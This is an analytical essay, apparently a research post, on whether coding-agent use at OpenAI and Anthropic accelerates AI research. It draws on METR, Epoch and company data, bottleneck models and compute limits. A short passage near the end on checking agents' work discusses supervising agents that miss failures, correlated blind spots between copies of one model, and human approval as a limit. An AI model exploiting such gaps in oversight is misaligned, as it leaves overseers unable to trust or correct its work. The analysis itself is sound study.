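The share rose from 2% to 8% over the year, but the 2% represents just two of 101 contributor-days, and Epoch's 90% interval for the starting quarter runs from 0.7% to 5.8%. The later quarters are a better guide. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share rose from 1% to 8.2%, or from about 6 contributor-days to about 69. Even for these quarters the intervals are too narrow, because Epoch treated every contributor-day as independent although they all come from the same 41 people.

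The estimate was still below 12 hours on three-quarters of contributor-days in the latest quarter. Since the third quarter of 2025, the share of days above 12 hours has grown 3.5-fold and the share above 24 hours almost 12-fold. Neither figure measures the growth in total output, because a modest general increase can multiply the number of days at the extreme end of the distribution, such as those above 24 hours.

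The three judges ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but disagreed about the hours. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR found that a similar method came within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but its judges read full records of the agents' work. Epoch's judges saw only the finished code, so METR's check doesn't apply to their estimates.

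A constant error of this kind would change the shares without creating an upward trend, but a change in how engineers write code could create one. The judges estimated the time needed to reproduce the exact code change, so if agents use more code to do the same job, the estimates may rise even though the result is no more useful. Dates are also a problem, because an engineer who works on something for a week but records all the code on Friday appears to have done a week's work in a day.

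Even perfect estimates would overstate what AI contributes, because people choose different tasks when they have it. In a survey of technical workers' use of AI, METR (2026) gave the example of a researcher who might use an agent to build an interactive data dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. METR therefore asked people how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long their tasks would have taken without it.

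Suppose an engineer works with an agent for eight hours, spending six on a repair that would have taken eight hours alone and two on a dashboard that would have taken 20. Epoch's method would count this as 28 hours of unaided work, 3.5 times what the engineer could have done alone. But without AI, the engineer would have made the repair and never started the dashboard. If the dashboard is worth as much as four hours of ordinary work, the day produced 12 hours' worth of value, 50% more than the engineer would have produced alone.

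This is why Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved. They are an upper bound only if the judges' hours are about right, and they leave out help with work that never reaches the repository, such as answering questions. They are also weak evidence about the August climb in agent use, because Epoch's data end in mid-June and most OpenAI researchers don't work on Codex.

OpenAI's success rates have the same weakness. An agent that completes a three-hour task nobody would otherwise have bothered with raises the success rate as much as one that completes an essential task.

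### Hours or minutes?

Naam thinks data from inside AI companies shows that agents are far weaker than popular forecasts assume. Many of those forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which compares AI performance on tasks with the time people need to complete them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. o3, one of the best models then available, had a 50% chance of success on tasks that took people about 110 minutes.

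Naam prefers a stricter standard, the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. On METR's tasks, that length had reached four hours by early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On real work, Naam estimates it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

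OpenAI's published success rates are enough for a rough check. One common way to estimate a time horizon assumes that

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Each doubling of t then lowers the left-hand side by the same amount, b. The two-to-four-hour group has its middle at about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the four-to-eight-hour group at about 5.7 hours. The curve through those two points gives the following horizons:

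| Month | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's, although this calculation makes no allowance for impossible tasks. It is a long extrapolation from tasks of several hours, so small changes in the success rate for those tasks change it a lot. The 80% horizon would be 9 minutes if the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks were 44%, and 26 minutes if it were 48%. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the horizon for the rest would be about 34 minutes. All of these are far below four hours, so Naam is right that agents at OpenAI are highly reliable only on tasks that take minutes.

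The comparison with METR's figures is less secure because it relies on a rule of thumb instead of direct tests on METR's tasks. The rule is that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined measure of general ability, double a model's 80% horizon. Using it, Naam calculated implied horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real horizons.

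METR's account of its method answers part of the criticism. According to Naam, METR knew that its times came from generally skilled programmers and that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might therefore need 16 minutes for a task that would take a capable newcomer more than two and a half hours. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for someone like that researcher, its estimates could be as little as a tenth of METR's for the same task.

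Naam replies that the gaps are bigger than tenfold. They are, but a full tenfold correction would leave only a factor of three or four. Epoch's judges differed by a factor of 2.5 on how long a typical code change would take, and a two-point change in one of OpenAI's success rates moves the 80% horizon by more than half. Errors of that size could explain the remaining gap, but they could equally be making it look smaller than it is.

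Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam acknowledges that METR has been working to improve this. A real request may have no single right answer, or may depend on a conversation that the agent can't access. Both sides therefore have good reason to expect lower success rates on real work than on METR's tasks. They disagree more about how fast those rates are improving.

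Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, would predict. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon also barely moved between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon alone therefore misses most of the improvement on longer tasks.

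The two horizons can diverge like this if agents fail some tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. The October rates are some evidence of this. If every 16 minutes of work carried an independent 20% chance of failure, an agent would complete a 2.8-hour task only about 10% of the time, but the actual rate was 46%. Agents may recover from many of their mistakes. The rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring to 25% for inference code, which suggests that failures may be concentrated in certain kinds of work. If so, an agent could often fail at one kind of task that takes minutes while reliably completing another that takes hours.

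Useful work doesn't always need 80% reliability either. Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes v hours. If the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

v + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time whenever v is less than p × T. For a three-hour task, this limit on checking time was 41 minutes at March's success rate and 83 minutes at October's. If checking took half an hour, the average saving rose from 11 minutes to 53. In this example, doubling the success rate more than quadrupled the time saved, which helps to explain why researchers handed over so much more work.

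This calculation assumes that the researcher catches every failure. But the researcher might not check results that an agent produces overnight and feeds into the next experiment. At 80% reliability, one result in five would be wrong, and the researcher might not find out which ones until the experiments that depended on them had finished.

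## Does more agent use make AI progress faster?

An agent that saves a researcher an hour speeds up AI progress only if that hour was holding something up. In its November update, OpenAI divided its measurements into the inputs to research (such as agents, data, staff and computing power), the process that turns them into models, and the outputs (improvements in what the models can do). The dollar value of agent use is an input, so it can double every month while models improve hardly any faster.

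### The work that agents don't speed up

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four writing code, three waiting for experiments to finish, and three deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, it takes only two working days. The whole project still takes 6.4 weeks, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast.

The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

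speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on work that agents can speed up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. That work now takes s ÷ k of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − s.

| Share of work that agents speed up | Speed-up if that work is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
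| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If agents affect only half the work, they can at most double the overall pace. Suppose k, the factor by which they speed up that half, started at 1 and doubled every month. The first doubling would make the work as a whole 33% faster, and the sixth would add only about 1.5%. Even these figures may overstate the gains, because doubling agent use may not double k, for instance when several agents attempt the same repair.

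The share s can grow too, and once k is large, raising s matters more than raising k. Better models can take on new kinds of work. If agents in the ten-week project also did two of the three weeks of planning and analysis, four times as fast as a person, s would rise from 40% to 60% and the project would take 4.9 weeks. Teams can also rearrange their work to suit agents, for instance by replacing a senior colleague's review with an automated test. The gains get bigger as s approaches 100%: going from 30% to 40% raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 1.4 to 1.7, but going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10.

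OpenAI wrote in its September report that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may also become a tighter limit. In the example, coding falls from 40% of the project to 6%. Coding agents have already removed more than a third of the project's original time, though someone who looked only at the new timetable might conclude that they barely matter.

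The formula assumes that the remaining work has to be done in full, but researchers have some choice. When code takes little effort to write, they can run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code counts to estimate how much this helps (Kwa 2026). A commenter on Kwa's post worked out that if coding had taken half of everyone's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, which with a strict bottleneck would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the time before.

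Either the extra code is less useful than the old code, or people can partly replace other work with code. A common model of the second case treats research output as the square root of code multiplied by everything else. With everything else unchanged, eight times the code would produce 2.8 times the research. Assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because Anthropic itself warned that the code count overstates the gain.

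### Research that has to happen in order

Even if agents took over all of the work, there could still be a limit to how much they speed up progress. Philip Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, argues that models of technological growth leave out how hard it is to divide research, coordinate the parts and combine the results. In the standard models, as Stewart explained in July, every doubling in the number of "virtual researchers" speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If each doubling added 40%, a year of monthly doublings would make progress 57 times as fast. Trammell finds that kind of extrapolation implausible. In his view, limits on parallel work could delay or prevent a technological singularity, in which progress becomes explosively fast.

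A research programme might have 100 one-day experiments, split into ten stages of ten, where no stage can be planned until the previous stage's results are in. One agent would need 100 days to finish it, and ten agents would need ten. A thousand agents would also need ten days, because only ten experiments can run at a time.

A laboratory can avoid some of the waiting by starting every version of the next stage it might need before the current stage ends. If each stage can end in one of three ways, running two stages at once means running the first alongside three versions of the second, then discarding two of those versions. This doubles the pace and quadruples daily agent use. Running three stages at once triples the pace and multiplies daily use by 13. Researchers with no limit on their tokens might well do this, and their use would then grow much faster than their progress.

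Trammell's argument applies more to the number of workers than to their quality. A better model might choose experiments well enough to finish in six stages what would otherwise take ten, which adding more copies of the old model could not achieve. But a stage that consists of a three-day training run would still take three days, unless someone made the training more efficient.

### Low apples and high apples

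How much agents can improve training is the subject of Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. An agent is a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower part of the tree, while a person is slower and can reach everything. If H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

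apples left = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share within the robot's reach, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples per dollar spent on them. The first term covers the lower part of the tree, which both can pick. The second covers the upper part, where only H makes a difference.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only half but find those ten times as fast per dollar. In the model, the best plan is to spend on agents until spending the next dollar on people would yield just as many apples. By then the agents have found 44. Spending the same amount again would yield five more apples if it went to agents and 11 if it went to people. Two agents are therefore worth less than twice as much as one, even when the first found more apples than a person could have for the same money.

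In most models of AI research, AI either makes researchers more productive or replaces them, and progress stays faster from then on. In the apple model, each new generation of agents causes a jump, and progress then returns to the rate that people can sustain, until the next generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty think the jumps would blur together in practice, because companies release models in quick succession and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

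They found some support in public records of AI research. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had an agent spend about two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the training time by roughly 11%. Most were adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a new human-invented optimiser called Muon cut the time by 21%. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon has since been used to train much larger models.

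Cunningham and Shetty's model measures agents by the length of task they can handle. If doubling that length lets agents improve the next generation by more than one further doubling, AI progress accelerates without human help. If it yields only 0.8 of a doubling, the gains shrink each time and add up to five doublings, including the first. Nobody has measured the size of this further gain at a leading laboratory. It depends on how many easy improvements remain undiscovered, and Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to have relatively few, since testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive.

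In this model, better agents justify spending more on the same problem, but not vastly more. In the example, if agents could reach 80% of the tree instead of 50%, the optimal spending on them would rise by 63%. The median OpenAI researcher's use rose about 48-fold between April and October. If the model is right, the researchers must have been using agents on many more problems, or spending on them well past the point where spending on people would have been better value.

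### What $10,000 buys

METR has since turned the idea into a measurement called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. The agent is better value than the person only on budgets smaller than that.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two of the most active contributors said, in effect, that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and called the estimate very uncertain. Six AI models worked alone on a March 2026 version of the program that already trained in under 90 seconds. Their horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

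GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, in runs that could cost up to $10,000. At METR's rate, the same money spent on human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

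That comparison is biased against the agents, because the figure for people covers only their labour, while experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR says its setup probably wasted computing power. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much, because the agents' gains had levelled off. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day, about what METR thinks a 1% improvement costs in human labour. Spending another $2,400 a day would not produce a second 1% improvement if the agents had already found all the improvements they could.

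The experiment separates the agents' contribution from human effort better than any figure from inside a company, because nobody helped the agents and the hardware stayed the same. The Princeton-led experiment also ran without human help. A larger budget probably wouldn't have gotten its two rejected papers accepted, since the agents didn't use all of the budget they had.

OpenAI's researchers mostly work alongside agents, and neither test covers that kind of use. METR would like to compare people with and without AI help but says such an experiment is difficult to organise. The models METR tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model could have a much longer horizon.

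### OpenAI's capability index

If agents were greatly speeding up research, OpenAI's models should be improving faster. iXBT reported that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but part of the gap could come from differences between the two versions of the index.

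Even a straight line on this index represents fast progress. By the five-point rule of thumb, gaining 14 points a year means that the length of task a model can do doubles nearly three times a year. The comparison shows only that progress has sped up far less than agent use, not that progress is slow.

It could also hide a recent change, even a near-doubling of the pace since August. Heavy agent use at OpenAI began in the summer of 2026, near the end of the period. Twelve months at 14 points a year followed by three months at 26 would average exactly 16.4, and a fitted trend line would be even less sensitive to such a recent change.

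Some agent work would not show up in the ECI even if it succeeded. OpenAI reported that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, as "both new hires and existing researchers" moved to it. These researchers' agent use counts towards the dollar totals, but their work is mostly meant to make models safer, which the ECI doesn't measure.

An index of this kind combines the effects of agents, computing power and human effort and can't separate them, so a faster trend would not necessarily be due to agents. Epoch's trend was 6 points a year before the first reasoning models arrived, and it more than doubled in 2024, when almost nobody was using coding agents heavily. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run models also grew around then. The change was clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the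 answers.

### A break in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining but before any further training. Also called pretraining loss, this measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing important results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

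In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted a line with one break to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowered loss as much as more than five years at the old rate.

The timing makes it unlikely that agents caused the break. The chart places models by release date, so OpenAI must have designed and trained the first of the faster-improving ones earlier, and the median researcher's agent use was still near zero in February. This fits Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

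Pachocki expects this to change. In mathematics, the models went quickly from threatening no one's job to solving one open problem after another. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This forecast relies on an analogy, and pretraining experiments take far longer to check than most proofs, but Pachocki has seen more of the data than anyone outside OpenAI.

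thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. But that change came in 2024, so by itself it could not produce a break in 2026. Another reason to doubt the curve is that the set of test code is small.

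A larger problem is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can raise ability a great deal without changing the loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared three models in a reply to Pachocki on 4 December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's version of the ECI they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

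This may be why the loss curve and the capability index differ so much for 2026. The loss curve shows progress seven times as fast, while the index shows it 17% faster over a somewhat longer period. The loss measures only pretraining, but it still reflects both bigger training runs and better methods. Plotting each model's loss against the computing used to train it would help separate the two. Models that reached the same loss with less computing would reflect better methods, but the plot wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had thought of them.

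### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. From August to October 2026, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's capability index, the AECI, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The evaluators judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

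METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR thought other possible causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, could explain why the acceleration started but not why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

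If that is right, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.6. According to the bottleneck formula, even infinitely fast agents would have to take over at least 38% of the work that sets the pace to produce that 1.6-fold speedup, and agents five times as fast as people would have to take over 47%. Both shares are high but not absurd for a company whose models write most of its code.

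METR accounts for the other causes and attributes most of what remains to AI, so any cause it overlooked or underestimated would inflate AI's share. Readers can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the full report ran to roughly 100 pages. METR saw how much Anthropic spent on running agents over time, a measure close to the one OpenAI publishes, but outsiders can't compare that spending with the index.

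Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his view that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR said its estimate might be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like an acceleration. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

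The shape of the curve is also debatable. A LessWrong user redrew METR's chart (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version keeps some acceleration. A jump from a bigger model comes at least partly from more computing power, so less of the speedup would be due to agents.

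The post gives Anthropic's recent trend as 29 points a year, nearly twice OpenAI's 16.4. The two scales seem close enough to compare roughly, since o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version and 142.7 on Epoch's, and o3 scores 149 and 147. If agent use mainly determined the pace, OpenAI would have to be using its agents much less, or much less effectively, than Anthropic. Naam's simpler explanation is that Anthropic started from behind and much of its acceleration was catching up. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work.

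Two differences help reconcile METR's findings that agents alone barely improved NanoGPT and that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, while the NanoGPT experiment excluded people by design. Anthropic was also using newer models.

### Agents or money?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the same acceleration, but they left open how much came from AI.

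More computing and more researchers could speed up progress without any help from agents. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of these two inputs, a company with 2.5 times the computing for experiments and 1.5 times the researchers would progress about 1.9 times as fast. This example overstates the acceleration, because inputs were also growing before October 2025, and some of that growth only made up for ideas becoming harder to find. Only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

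METR's finding about training computing doesn't settle this, since a company can keep the computing for its largest training runs on trend and still spend much more on small experiments, data and salaries. However, METR had access to headcount and to computing figures for several areas, which Imas and Garicano presumably lacked. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train is consistent with METR's view that sheer scale was not the cause, but it doesn't cover experiments.

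Spending and AI also overlap as explanations, because running agents costs money. Part of any rise in research spending may therefore be a rise in agent use. An analysis that doesn't count agents' running costs separately from other computing could attribute the agents' effect to spending.

A company could get a clearer answer by doubling the agent budgets of randomly chosen teams for three months while keeping their staff and their computing power for experiments the same. All teams would need a common measure of progress, such as how much they reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. If the teams with doubled budgets did only a few per cent better than the rest, the latest doubling in agent use would have contributed little, even if agents as a whole helped a great deal.

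## How long could use keep doubling every month?

Monthly doubling multiplies use by 4,096 in a year. The median OpenAI researcher, who used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, would be using about $9.8 million worth a day by October 2027. To estimate OpenAI's total, the table assumes 1,000 researchers, each using the median amount. The headcount is an illustrative round number that does not come from OpenAI.

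| Month | Use per researcher per day | Yearly rate for 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $2,400 | $0.9 billion |
| January 2027 | $19,200 | $7 billion |
| April 2027 | $153,600 | $56 billion |
| July 2027 | $1.2 million | $450 billion |
| October 2027 | $9.8 million | $3.6 trillion |

In just under six months, agent use would pass $50 billion a year, which was roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in November, according to The Wall Street Journal. The October 2027 total would be more than three times the whole AI industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

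The true average is higher than the median because heavy users pull it up. It was at least $3,260 a day in October, and about $11,400 if use follows a lognormal distribution. In the lognormal case, the total would pass $50 billion in three and a half months. But list prices probably overstate what the use costs OpenAI. If the real cost is a quarter of the list price, it reaches $50 billion two months later than the list value does. A twofold error in the starting level moves the date by only one month.

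Slower growth wouldn't add much time either. If the total in the table grew 62% a month, as the median did in October, it would still pass $50 billion in a little over eight months.

### A small user in a large fleet

The supply of chips is growing far more slowly than agent use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every five and a half months. That estimate accounts for chips' memory and the links between chips. Arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also reports that the company has committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026.

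Researchers' agents can outgrow the fleet for a while because they start as a small part of it. If they take up a share s of the fleet now and their use doubles every month, then

share after t months = s × (2 ÷ g)ᵗ

where g is the fleet's own monthly growth factor, about 1.14 if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. The agents fill the fleet when the share reaches 100%:

| Share in October | Months to fill a fixed fleet | Months to fill a fleet growing 4.6-fold a year |
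|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 4% | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 8% | 3.6 | 4.5 |

With 1,000 researchers, coding-agent use of $0.9 billion a year would be just under 2% of a $50 billion computing budget, or 8% using the lognormal average. The real share is probably between these two figures, though both are too high if list prices overstate the cost.

Counting chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that they hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $2,400 a day pays for 50. A thousand researchers each spending that much would use 50,000, or 3% of the fleet. After five doublings, they would need 1.6 million.

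OpenAI would have to take chips from other work well before its agents used the whole fleet. A fleet growing 4.6-fold a year adds about 14% to its capacity each month, so new chips can cover the next doubling only while agents use less than 14% of the fleet. If agents used between 1% and 8% in October, they would reach 14% one to five months later. OpenAI would have to divert chips sooner if it also needed new ones for its customers.

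OpenAI probably does need the computing it uses to serve customers and train models. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. Turning customers away costs OpenAI revenue. Cutting back on training would delay the next model, which researchers want partly because it would be a better agent.

Taking chips from experiments would undermine the agents' own work. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost. If the share at OpenAI were 80%, every dollar spent on running agents would require four dollars of experiments, and the two together would fill the fleet nearly three months sooner than the table shows. The real share is probably lower, because much of OpenAI's agent use, such as answering technical questions, needs no experiments.

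OpenAI can't easily overcome these limits by buying more computing power. Epoch AI argues that, because capital spending is already so high, speeding up the production of computing power would take "dramatic economic changes".

### When agents cost more than people

In its September report, OpenAI compared agents with human labour by time, counting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Comparing them by price requires a figure for pay. The Decoder reported that METR assumed $150 an hour for human work on NanoGPT, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the median researcher's agents cost half as much as a person in August and twice as much in October. At the 90th percentile, they cost 19 times as much.

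OpenAI probably pays many researchers more than this. For a researcher who costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, the median researcher's agent use in October still cost less than that, but one more doubling would make it cost more.

Other companies may reach the same point later. The consultancy Gartner projected that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, according to ITPro. But most companies pay for their tokens, so they would presumably check what they were getting for the money before letting spending grow that far.

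In April, the median researcher's $50 a day of agent use cost as much as 20 minutes of human work at METR's rate, so agents that saved half an hour were well worth the money. To justify $2,400 a day, agents have to do work worth 16 hours of a person's time. At a quarter of list price, they would need to do only four hours' worth, which is much more plausible.

OpenAI's staff survey suggests that some of the use may not be worth its list price. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep agents. If each person is worth $1,200 a day, the agents are worth $480 a day per team member, a fifth of the October median of $2,400. At $4,000 a day per person, the agents are worth $1,600, which is still below the median. People may be bad at answering such questions, but researchers who pay nothing for tokens have no reason to stop when the next dollar of use is worth less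 than a dollar.

Each further doubling costs as much as everything the researcher already uses. The next one would cost as much as two more people at METR's rate, and the one due in April 2027 would cost as much as 64. If every doubling added the same value, say $10,000 a day, three more would be worthwhile. If each added ten times that value, six would be worthwhile, which is only three more months of growth.

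The value of extra attempts at a single task falls even faster. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the researcher can recognise a success. Going from one attempt to two raises the chance of at least one success by 25 percentage points. Going from four to eight adds eight points, and going from eight to sixteen adds less than one. For use to keep doubling, researchers would have to keep finding new tasks worth the money.

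### Checking the work

More tasks also mean more results to check. In *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) discusses *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA. In the paper's account, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying it depends on people, whose capacity hardly changes. In such an economy, people spend much of their time monitoring agents.

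The average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for about 46 hours a day in total in October. A researcher who spent four hours a day checking their work could spend about five minutes on each hour of it. After six more doublings of running time, that would fall to five seconds. Running time has been doubling more slowly than use measured in dollars, so those six doublings would probably take eight or nine months instead of six.

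Researchers could have agents check other agents. If one supervising agent could review the work of ten others and report only what mattered, a person could oversee ten times as many, enough for more than three further doublings. The benefit depends on the supervisors' accuracy. If agents fail 54% of the time, and a supervisor passes all the good work but misses one failure in five, 19% of the work it passes is wrong. A second supervisor of the same quality would cut this to under 5% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But two copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, so the improvement would be smaller.

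The supervisors' tokens would also count as agent use, so heavy checking could keep the dollar figures rising even after the amount of finished research levelled off.

Safety measures have had less effect on growth so far. Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing bill brings any limit on computing forward by about eight days. A pause in training can free up chips for agents, and median use kept rising during the August restrictions. But OpenAI has said it will slow or stop developing or deploying systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. If it withdrew its best model from internal use, researchers would have to use older, less capable agents. Requiring a person to approve each important action would limit use more tightly, because agent use would then depend directly on how much attention people could give it.

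### Cheaper tokens

More efficient software and chips let OpenAI run more agents on the same budget. Besides the 20% cut in serving costs, the company said that other software changes had made token generation over 15% more efficient, The Tribune reported. OpenAI has also designed Jalapeño, a chip for running models, and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. In tests on three public models, the chip's peak output of tokens per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of commercial systems.

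If OpenAI got the full benefit of all three improvements across its whole fleet, it could process about 2.7 times as many tokens. Use that doubles every month grows by that much in less than a month and a half, and installing the chips will take far longer.

Better models could allow use to grow faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Combined with 4.6-fold growth in capacity, a 9-fold fall would allow 41 times as much work of a given quality after a year. A 900-fold fall would allow 4,140 times as much, about the same as the 4,096-fold growth from a year of monthly doubling. Both figures count better chips twice, though, because better chips contribute to both the growth in capacity and the fall in cost. Researchers also mostly want the best available model rather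 than last year's performance at a lower price.

Epoch's doubling time is for the dollar value of use at list prices, so price cuts could also end the monthly doubling even if token use kept growing as fast as before.

### Exponential or S-shaped?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which growth is fast at first and slows as use approaches a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

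U(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so U is close to K × e^(r(t − m)), which is ordinary exponential growth. If use starts out doubling every month and has reached a share x of its ceiling, it grows over the next month by a factor of 2 ÷ (1 + x):

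| Share of ceiling already reached | Growth over the next month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 14% |

Errors of 10% in the monthly figures can hide a slowdown until use reaches about a tenth of the ceiling. By the time the slowdown is obvious, use can double only two or three more times.

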